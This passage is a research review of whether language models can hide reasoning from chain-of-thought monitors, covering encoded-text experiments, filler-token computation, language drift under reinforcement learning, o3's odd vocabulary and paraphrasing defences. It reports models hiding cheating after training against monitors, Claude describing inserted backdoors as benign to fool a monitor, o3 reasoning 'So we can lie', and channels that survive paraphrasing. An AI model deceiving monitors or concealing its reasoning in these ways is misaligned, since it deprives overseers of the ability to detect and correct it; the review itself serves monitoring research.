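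The success rate was at most 11% in all 18 combinations, and zero in most. When the models reasoned openly, they solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18. Some models ignored the instruction to hide their work, and some refused. Others wrote text whose initials spelled nothing, or used the code but got the problem wrong. When models solved a substantial share of the hidden problems, the monitor usually caught them, and most of the texts it missed came with wrong answers. The same monitor missed nearly everything in Karpov's counting task, but the models in that task already had the numbers they were to hide.

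Some of these problems were too big for the channel. Opus 4.6 would have needed about 100 sentences to record every running total in a sum of 25 numbers, and in the counting task even the best models became unreliable after eight sentences. Recording one or two subtotals could still have helped. Haiku 4.5's arithmetic problems had only five numbers of at most two digits, so their intermediate results might have fitted into about ten sentences, but its success rate there was also no higher than 0.11. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against reasoning through sentence initials, but weaker evidence about channels that carry more information per sentence.

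It also relied on instructions alone, without fine-tuning. Dropping the natural cover text doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to Karpov's survey of earlier work, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) found that models lose accuracy when they reason in unfamiliar ciphers.

### Why Karpov compared the code with dots

A model that writes a paragraph about coffee and then answers a sum correctly may not have encoded anything in the paragraph, because it could have worked on the sum internally while writing. Having the model write filler dots instead allows similar internal work, but the dots can't carry a code. If the model does as well after dots as after encoded text, there is no reason to think the code helped. Roger and Greenblatt used random opening sentences for the same purpose.

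Karpov compared the two methods on the same problems and counted those where only one worked. Encoded text counted as working if the answer was correct and escaped the monitor, while dots needed only a correct answer. He then repeated the two arithmetic tasks without the table that assigned a letter to each digit, in case memorising it had interfered with the models' arithmetic.

| Model | Code won | Dots won | Code won, no letter table | Dots won, no letter table |
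|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 | 2 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 | 5 | 5 |

The 128 to 0 result seems too lopsided for dots alone to explain. Opus 4.6 attempted 150 problems, 50 of them long sums, so it must have solved at least 28 of the long sums after writing dots. When it answered such sums directly, it got 1% right. In the repeat without the letter table, writing dots beat answering directly only five times. Perhaps the model wrote some of its working among the dots in the main experiment. Sonnet 4.6's results are more convincing because they hardly changed between the two experiments.

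For the GPT models, the differences are small enough to be chance. But even a tie counts against encoded reasoning, because a useful code should beat dots. Overall, the code did no better against direct answers. Its only clear win was 9 to 2, with GPT-5.4-mini on equations, and chance alone would produce a result like that about once in 30 comparisons.

The dots are only a control here, not another way to hide reasoning, because a monitor would immediately notice 400 dots at the start of an answer.

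### What models compute over filler tokens

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much filler tokens help 13 leading models. The models had to answer immediately, either with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

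| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had to write the filler themselves, which the researchers warn may have distorted their results. Opus 4.5's gains are more reliable because the researchers inserted the filler. The effect of each kind of filler also varied by model. Counting did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, but some of the 16 other kinds did.

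*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internal states of two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. With ten dots after the question, DeepSeek's internal state contained the first number at the early dots, the second number at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, its internal state usually contained both numbers but not the sum.

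To check that the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the model's stored state at the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer became much more likely in many more cases. The dots look empty to a reader, but the researchers recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from the internal states.

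Dots give a model more room to work in parallel but don't allow a longer chain of steps. In written reasoning, a word can carry a result back to the model's first layer, but a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it carries no result back. Measurements by Brauer and colleagues are consistent with this. On systems of equations, where 25 dots also helped, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model reasoned openly, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Encoded text could in principle allow the longer chain, because its tokens depend on the result.

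Silent computation can also serve a purpose that the text doesn't show. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, the model answered "N/A" for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without it, and was no less accurate on even products. This rule is very simple, since a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. On two harder rules about remainders, filler made no significant difference.

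The same researchers tried to train Qwen3-235B to put reasoning about one question into its written answer to another. In one version, a monitor penalised any visible sign of the second question in the first answer. The model scored 96.5% on the second question, but it did just as well when the researchers replaced its first answer with a single random token, so it can't have relied on reasoning in that answer. In all the versions with two questions, the model found an easier way to earn its reward.

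### Forty minutes of work without a written step

Newer models can do far more without written working. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

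*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a forum post from September, reaches a similar figure with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail problems 2 to 96 hours long. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, so they contained too few hard problems to show where it begins to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary tests with problems of that length and counted every problem as a failure. On the short-answer tests, this lowered the estimate from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes.

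Some of the results hold without that assumption. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the one before, without error. It also solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems without written working, and about 90% when the numbers from 1 to 500 followed the question. It still did poorly on some puzzles, solving 31% of the sudokus.

According to Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without written steps, as are models with certain changes to their architecture. Developers pursue better prediction for its own sake, so this ability will probably keep growing even if nobody aims for it.

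### Leaving content out of the reasoning

A model can also keep something from a monitor by not writing it down. In early 2026, Lee, He and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* by asking models to solve problems while restricting what they wrote in their reasoning, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such restrictions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, called this weakness reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026).

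By December, the evidence was less reassuring. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still had trouble doing so consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models explicitly what to leave out, and its report gives no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

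A model can leave a step out of its written reasoning without using a code. But if the answer depends on that step, the model must either do it silently, without writing it down, or write it in other words, which a monitor may recognise. Control over wording is therefore most useful to a model that can also do a lot of work silently, and GPT-6 Astra's gains in silent work make this combination more serious than it was in March.

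### Does silent reasoning replace encoded text?

For now, the ability to reason silently probably reduces the need for encoded text more than it makes encoding easier. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down gains nothing from using a code, which could introduce errors or be detected by a monitor. As models improve, the problems that still require writing become longer. Opus 4.6 could already do so much silently that Karpov had to give it sums of 25 numbers, so it had more to encode than Haiku 4.5 did.

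On very long problems, though, the two abilities could work together. On a four-hour problem that divides neatly into stages, a model that can do six minutes of work at a time would have to record 39 intermediate results, while one that can do 40 minutes at a time would have to record only five. If each result were a digit or two, five of them might fit into the eight or so sentences that the best models in the counting task could sometimes encode correctly.

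Reliability is a serious obstacle to this. The forum post estimates the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time, and if each of six stages had a 50% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 1.6% of the time. By the same calculation, Astra succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about a minute and a half, and four hours of work would take 160 stages of that length. The model would also have to write convincing prose about something else while doing this work, which Astra did not have to do in these tests.

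Astra is much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 at silent reasoning, but barely better at hiding messages. In the forum post's comparison, it scored 38 percentage points higher on competition mathematics without written working, one point higher on encoding hidden messages, and no higher on decoding them. Karpov's reasoning experiment included no model newer than GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether Astra's silent reasoning would make up for its lack of progress in hiding messages.

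## What training does to the language of reasoning

The models in Karpov's experiments hid their reasoning because a researcher told them to, but training can also make a model's reasoning harder to read without anyone asking for that. If developers reward only the final answer, nothing in training keeps the reasoning in ordinary English. If they also penalise certain words, the model gets a higher reward by finding another way to write the same thing.

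### Rewarding only the answer

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a model attempts each problem many times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. An odd word in a successful attempt becomes more likely too, whether or not it helped. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce example solutions token by token, so strange wording counts as an error.

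Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, express this difference mathematically. They define a model's language drift as the average, over questions *x*, of

Σ P(z, y | x) ln [P(z, y | x) ÷ π(z, y | x)]

where *z* is the written reasoning and *y* the answer. P is the probability that a person would write them, and π is the probability that the model would. Drift is large when the model hardly ever writes what people often write. The reward depends only on how often the model reaches the right answer:

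π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) π(z | x)

This sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so all reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the same reward, however it is worded. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under such a reward, while supervised training keeps it below a fixed ceiling. The proof shows how much drift training permits, but it doesn't show that drift will happen.

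They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to choose between performance and readable reasoning. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a kind of problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would write but errs only once in a thousand attempts. Its drift is 0.37. If it errs once in a million attempts, its drift is 1.06, and the figure grows without limit as errors get rarer, even though the model still writes perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift can come from the answers, but argue that if the same reasoning would lead people to a wrong answer and leads the model to a right one, its meaning has changed.

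Better evidence of a trade-off comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1-Zero model, trained in this way, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance.

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics, by reinforcement learning and by supervised training on written solutions, with five runs of each. They measured how readable the reasoning was by showing part of it to other models, without the question, and asking them to guess the answer. In the last two columns below, a negative number means reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training.

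| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Readability to other models | Readability to other runs of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop once it had answered. The other two models had to learn something new, and theirs was the only reasoning that became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift is a side effect of learning new tasks. The runs also seem to have drifted in different directions, since Llama and Gemma models trained on the same problems had trouble reading one another's reasoning. If large models do the same, a model closely related to the one developers want to monitor may be no better at reading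 its reasoning than an unrelated one.

This finding is based on only three small models and one set of problems. The comparison models had also learned to copy human solutions, so part of the gap may exist because their writing improved, not because the other models' writing got worse. Differences in accuracy don't explain the gap, which remained for Llama and Gemma when the researchers compared versions that scored about the same.

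### Penalising particular words

Skaf and colleagues tested what happens when developers do put pressure on the wording. Their reward was

r = r_task − p_CoT

where the first term rewards a correct answer and the second is a penalty for each forbidden string in the reasoning. In two of their three tasks, the penalty was 1 − e^(−kn), with *n* the weighted number of forbidden strings. For the coin task described below, *k* was 0.075, so ten strings at full weight cost about 0.53 and reduced the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.47. A model could avoid the penalty by writing nothing, so Skaf and colleagues also penalised very short answers. They introduced the forbidden strings only after the model had begun to learn the task.

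In the first task, a small Qwen model multiplied two numbers and lost reward for writing the multiplication sign. It switched to a word for multiplication. When the researchers banned that word and several similar ones, it used a typesetting command. When they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a look-alike character that wasn't on the list. Its method of multiplication stayed the same throughout.

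The second task was to track a coin through a series of flips without naming its sides. The model learned to use single letters, which had no obvious connection to the words they replaced and differed between runs. To check whether the model relied on these letters in its reasoning, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of that reasoning themselves on 320 problems.

| How the reasoning began | Correct answers |
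|---|---|
| Left to the model | 98% |
| A label for the first flip, with no letter | 98% |
| The label and one fixed letter | 56% |
| The label and the other letter | 55% |

A fixed letter is wrong for about half the problems, so a model that takes its next step from the letter will be wrong about half the time. Ignoring the letter would leave its accuracy unchanged. The scores are close to what a model that uses the letter would get.

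In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed. It lost reward for writing certain characters' names and began to use nicknames and other substitutes. It soon did the same in test stories with names that hadn't appeared in training, so it had learned to replace names in general. Its score fell when it first dropped the names and recovered as the substitutes appeared, which suggests that it needed the substitutes to answer well. But the evidence for this is weaker than for the coin task, because the researchers didn't repeat the insertion test here.

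Skaf and colleagues worry that penalizing something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a model to hide more serious things. Their experiment doesn't show this, since the model only switched from some names to others. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier account of the work, describes a case closer to garbled text. In a logic task, a model evaded the search for a forbidden word by adding a letter to it and using that misspelling from then on.

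### What changes when the monitor can read

A search for fixed strings is a very weak monitor, and another model would have understood almost everything these models wrote. The experiments therefore show that training moves a model to the nearest wording that isn't banned, but not whether it can find wording that a competent reader can't follow. Skaf and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Only one of three runs found even a simple code for the coin within six hours.

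Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model. GPT-4o was very effective at catching the model cheating on coding tasks. When they trained a model against such a monitor, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This is a serious failure of monitoring, but it doesn't require encoded reasoning, because this kind of cheating takes little reasoning and a model can leave it out of the text.

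Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) describes a harder test. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 programming problems and told it to add a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the program misbehave on a particular input. Both the honest and the hidden task benefit from reasoning. One monitor read only the finished code, another read the reasoning and code together, and a third ran both checks separately. All were built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and set to flag about 1% of honest solutions. The researchers then trained Sonnet 3.7 against each monitor and measured whether more reasoning produced more working backdoors that the monitor missed.

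Nearly every doubling of the reasoning's length helped Claude a little against the monitor that saw only code. Claude discussed the backdoor at length in its reasoning and made it work more reliably. Claude seems to have learned to persuade the monitor that read its reasoning. It wrote obvious backdoors and described them as sensible handling of unusual cases. The text was readable, but the monitor accepted the description. Longer reasoning didn't help when Claude faced both monitors, because the code-only monitor was not shown these descriptions.

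Anthropic designed the experiment to favour hidden reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, it trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 on examples of the model's own successful reasoning, reworded to look innocent, and it tested the model against the same monitors used in training. But it used several orders of magnitude less computing power than commercial training, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions about commercial-scale training. Sonnet 3.7 is also much less capable than current models.

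The same work includes a simpler experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose reasoning on mathematics problems had to be useful and unreadable but didn't have to look innocent. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how unreadable it was. At first the model got high ratings by attaching a long stretch of gibberish to a normal solution, so the researchers told the rater to judge only the lines that looked most like mathematics. After that change, the model wrote near-gibberish that hardly helped it solve the problems, even after about 4,000 training steps and a billion tokens. Baroni and Baker (2025), in *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*, also failed when they tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reach right answers through reasoning that misled other models. They had five days and little experience with reinforcement learning, so their failure adds little evidence.

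These failures probably all occur because a model can easily hit on a synonym by accident, but not on a general code. Half-encoded reasoning works less well on the problem and still looks suspicious, so training doesn't reward the intermediate attempts. Teaching the code by example avoids this difficulty, but it can make the model worse at its tasks. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Stickland and colleagues in which models trained to reason in a cipher solved 37.6% of honest tasks, down from 66.6%. This doesn't rule out a slower process in which words change meaning gradually and the reasoning stays useful at every step.

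### The strange wording of o3

The best-known possible example of that process is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In September of that year, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published parts of its reasoning in a study of scheming. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions" from a passage where o3 decided to lie about scientific data. The model's reasoning also used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" far more often than ordinary English does, sometimes several times in a row.

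There are three main explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Where the odd words should appear | Effect of replacing them with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Private shorthand | Wherever the idea they stand for comes up | The answers get worse |
| Leftovers of training | Anywhere, including easy and harmless tasks | Little or none |
| An attempt to hide | Mainly where the model has something to conceal | The answers get worse |

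Some of the words do behave like shorthand. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined versions of o3 saved during its capability training, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in early versions but became more common in later ones, which increasingly used them to mean whatever might be checking or grading the model from outside the task. "Redwood", from the name of an AI safety organisation, came to stand for almost anything connected with deception or testing. A monitor could easily miss such words because each is ordinary English, and the researchers found them only after reading extensively by hand.

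A private vocabulary need not be efficient. Common words are already single tokens, so an abbreviation can take more tokens than the word it replaces, and repeating "disclaim" several times in a row saves no tokens.

That sort of repetition looks more like a leftover from training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes that many patterns in written reasoning are accidents of training that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. A reward for correct answers could easily produce them, because it doesn't distinguish the useful parts of a successful attempt from the useless ones. Schoen has since said that the extreme repetition in o3 came almost entirely from the later safety training, which worked directly on the reasoning text, while the new meanings arose earlier. If so, o3's odd wording includes at least two phenomena with different causes.

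The idea that o3 was hiding something has the least support. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that o3 learned its adversarial manner from contradictory pressures in training. But the odd words were more common when o3 answered difficult science questions than in the tests for scheming, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were using them to hide something. o3 also wrote openly about deception, which a model that had learned to disguise its intentions would have avoided. In one transcript from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, it reasons that nobody can check its answers and adds, "So we can lie".

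Evidence is mixed on whether the odd words themselves help a model reason. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who removed illegible stretches from the reasoning of several models and found that their performance fell considerably. This is evidence that some of the text is useful, but deleting it also removes tokens over which a model can compute silently. Cleaner tests would replace the odd words with the same amount of filler or reword them in plain English.

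Shorthand can keep a monitor from understanding a model's reasoning even when the model is not trying to hide anything. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from o3's reasoning why it took some misaligned actions, because the text was compatible with several motives.

### How readable current models are

Odd wording also appears in the reasoning of models later than o3. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from METR's evaluation, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". In tests for OpenAI's system card on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, so another model could presumably read them easily, but many human reviewers could not.

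The largest reported change came with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models', and harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. Forkast, a trade news site, attributes this to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model pass its internal results through some of its layers again before it writes a token. Such a design would weaken the argument that long calculations must pass through the text.

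A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor without being written in code. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports no sign of steganographic reasoning and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits other tests, in which Astra improved much more at working silently than at hiding messages. But a good code would be hard to detect, so the strength of OpenAI's evidence depends on how thoroughly it looked. Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to, although it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

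Astra also has much more control over how it words its reasoning. Forkast gives its score on this as 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that developers can produce such control without meaning to. It trained open models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions about its form, and the models then followed such instructions better on both the test that the examples came from and a second one. Models' weak control over their reasoning, which OpenAI called reassuring in March, may therefore be easy to strengthen.

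Readable reasoning can also mislead, because a monitor may understand every sentence and still not know which ones the answer depended on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step in a model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching the answer. A reader could identify the important steps from the text alone fairly well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

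### Policies on training against the reasoning

Anthropic describes the current best practice in the industry as not using reasoning monitors in training, partly because of the results from Baker and colleagues. Developers who follow this practice resist the temptation to train away bad intentions they find in a model's reasoning, and accept some bad reasoning so that they can still see it. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core goal of its research.

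Keeping to the policy has proved difficult. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so. OpenAI seems to have avoided such exposure, according to Redwood Research.

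Redwood Research thinks that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward system would probably have caught the large error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The same sample would miss the smaller error 99% of the time. To catch the smaller error, Redwood suggests automatically changing only the reasoning in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

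It is unclear how much harm these errors did. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the errors are the main reason. He thinks it is mainly because the models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so training that makes the answers look good also tidies up the reasoning. A rule against rewarding the reasoning directly would not prevent this. It also would not protect a new model that is first trained on an older model's reasoning, which may already have been tidied.

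Safety training raises a similar problem. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which tempts a model to falsify a log, o3 reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of attempts at the end of capability training and in 2.7% by release. Its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

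DeepSeek's penalty for mixing languages also affects wording, but it pushes the model towards readable text, whereas a penalty on admissions of cheating removes the admission. Because the language of reasoning can drift, developers have a reason to want the first kind of penalty. The experiments by Skaf and colleagues suggest caution even with that kind, because a model penalised for certain wording learns to use wording that the penalty doesn't cover.

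## Paraphrasing and cleaning text to remove hidden content

Developers can also rewrite a model's text before another model, or the same model, reads it. They can do this without finding or even suspecting a hidden message. The rewriting can range from correcting the spelling to having a second model paraphrase every sentence.

### Correcting spelling, spaces and characters

A cleaning program removes a pattern code completely if its output is the same whichever pattern the sender chose. A good spelling corrector does this with the sentence about the train to Leeds. But each cleaning step changes only one feature of the text, so it removes only the codes that use that feature.

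| Step | Codes it removes | Codes it leaves | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce every run of spaces to one | Single and double spaces | Line breaks and everything in the words | Program code, tables laid out with spaces |
| Delete invisible characters and replace look-alikes | Zero-width characters, letters borrowed from another alphabet | Everything a reader can see | Persian text, many emoji, names in other alphabets |
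| Correct the spelling | Which words have errors, and which errors | Choices between correct forms, such as "grey" and "gray" | Unusual names, program code, exact quotations |
| Split the text into tokens afresh | Odd splits, such as "week" and "end" for "weekend" | Everything in the text itself | Almost nothing |

The last step matters mainly when a model reads its own reasoning, because the software may keep the tokens exactly as the model wrote them. Text sent to a different model usually goes through a tokenizer again anyway.

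When software cleans a model's own reasoning, it also has to discard the internal results the model stored for each token of the original text. Models store these results to avoid repeating work, but a model that still has them can draw on the original version even after the text has changed. Without them, the model has to process the cleaned text from the start, which takes time.

Spelling correction also has to be accurate. The automatic tool that Zhu and colleagues tried restored only about two-thirds of suspicious words correctly. If such a tool turns "trian" into "trial", a receiver could still notice an odd word where the error was. When the message itself is garbled, correction leaves it in place and makes it easier for a monitor to read.

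Cleaning text does the most damage where exact characters matter. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong together, so removing them breaks the program or changes what it does. A code formatter avoids this by working out the program's structure and printing it again in a standard layout. This removes most messages hidden in the spacing without changing what the program does, but it leaves comments and variable names unchanged.

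Correcting spelling can't remove a message hidden in a key or checksum, because these strings have no correct spelling to restore. A common type of file checksum has 64 characters and could hold 256 bits, far more than most sentences could. Software can confirm that a checksum is genuine by recomputing it from the file, but it can't check a random session key this way.

None of these steps replaces one correct word with another, so removing a code hidden in the wording requires a paraphraser. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes instructions for a paraphraser that does both cleaning and rewording. The model must assume that spacing, punctuation, synonyms, sentence lengths or first letters may carry a code, and choose all of these itself. It must still keep every fact, including the degree of doubt in a phrase like "roughly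 37%".

### Roger and Greenblatt's test of paraphrasing

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information gets past a paraphraser. Each trial had four steps:

1. An encoder received a question *Q* and a random string of bits *M*, and wrote an answer *A*₁ with *M* hidden in it.
2. A paraphraser rewrote the answer as *A*₂.
3. A decoder, which had the question and *A*₂, tried to recover *M*.
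4. A judge, GPT-4, scored both answers by comparing each with a reference answer from an older model.

Without the last step, the paraphraser could win by deleting everything, and the encoder could win by writing nonsense that is hard to reword.

The encoders were programs that could call GPT-4 several times or control which tokens a Llama model picked. They could also share keys and settings with the decoder. Roger and Greenblatt made the encoders stronger than they expected unaided models of the time to be, so that the test would be more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

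Roger and Greenblatt used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser in most of their tests. A paraphraser that can read a hidden message might also preserve it, so developers need one they trust to be unable to read it. Because developers can train the paraphraser after the stronger model is finished, Roger and Greenblatt left out schemes that worked only by exploiting the quirks of one paraphraser.

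The experiments used 256 varied instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well chatbots handle ordinary requests, and 254 mathematics questions from AQUA-RAT. On the mathematics questions, the judge considered only the quality of the explanation, not whether the final answer was right. One version of the paraphraser was told only to keep the meaning. The other also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it, which removed more hidden information because it cut irrelevant details such as a chatbot's supposed age.

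Paraphrasing almost always left less than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the schemes that hurt answer quality most got more than 1 bit through. The paraphraser reduced quality by 8% on the open-ended instructions, but on mathematics the loss was very small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

A paraphraser that sees the question could be answering it again. To check this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write a new explanation for GPT-4's final answer. The judge preferred the paraphrases, which kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage.

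The made-up names described earlier, such as a town called "NNOLMH", were among the hardest codes to remove. Roger and Greenblatt explain this with a simple model. Suppose the message has *n* bits, and the receiver and the paraphraser each spot it with probability *q*, independently of each other. The message arrives only if the receiver spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about

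*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

With a 30-bit message and a 90% chance of spotting it, the code conveys an average of 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser removes nine messages out of ten. Penalising suspicious answers ruled out the blatant versions, but a version that avoided suspicion still conveyed an average of 2 bits.

At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output added only 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, and this delay matters more for an agent that can't take its next step until the paraphrase is ready.

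### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

A long piece of written reasoning might run to 120 kilobytes, or about 20,000 words. At 3 bits per kilobyte, 360 hidden bits would survive. That is enough for a 256-bit encryption key or about ten ten-digit numbers, but very little for hidden reasoning. In Karpov's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed about 100 digits, or roughly 330 bits, to record every running total in a sum of 25 numbers. Hiding the working for that one sum would use up nearly all 360 bits.

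Roger and Greenblatt similarly calculate that if steganography can carry at most 2 bits per kilobyte, a model that can read at most 100 kilobytes at once can read at most 200 hidden bits. They think this limit would prevent attacks that depend on a long explanation, such as how to exploit a complicated bug. To find out how many bits are too many for a particular dangerous task, they suggest testing whether models can do it while exchanging only a limited number of bits.

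A low limit doesn't help when the message can be very short. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a single bit might be enough for AI systems to coordinate a sudden takeover, if all they need is a signal to begin.

The figure of 360 bits also applies only if the paraphraser rewrites each part of the reasoning before the model reads it back. If it rewrites only the finished trace, it can stop a message to someone else, but the model has already used any hidden notes to itself. Until the text is rewritten, the limit is its entropy, which was roughly 600 bits per kilobyte for Llama 2. A model that writes ten kilobytes between paraphrases can therefore use up to 6,000 hidden bits in that stretch, of which about 30 survive into the next. No model is known to come close to using that much, but paraphrasing at shorter intervals would lower the limit for each stretch.

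Paraphrasing at shorter intervals leaves less room for hidden work, but Roger and Greenblatt doubt that a paraphraser could do much with only a few tokens at a time. They suggest dividing a problem into parts and paraphrasing the reasoning on each part before the next model uses it.

### Paraphrasing as a test of the wording

Paraphrasing can also show whether a model depends on a code. If a model stores useful information in its exact wording, it should do worse when someone changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so a model that does equally well didn't need the original words.

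Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested paraphrasing on a 175-billion-parameter chatbot with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had a language model reword the beginning of the chatbot's reasoning, then had the chatbot continue from there and answer. The rewording model was not given the question, so it couldn't add anything to help answer it. The researchers didn't reword the end of the reasoning because it usually states the answer, which any faithful paraphrase would repeat. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the question sets.

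Only one of the eight tasks, a set of algebra problems, was a strong test, because reasoning raised accuracy on it from 28% to 43%. Reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on six of the other tasks and lowered it on the last, so those seven showed little or no benefit that a code could explain. The finding is also old. In the same paper, Lanham and colleagues found that filler dots didn't help the chatbot, but some newer models do benefit from filler.

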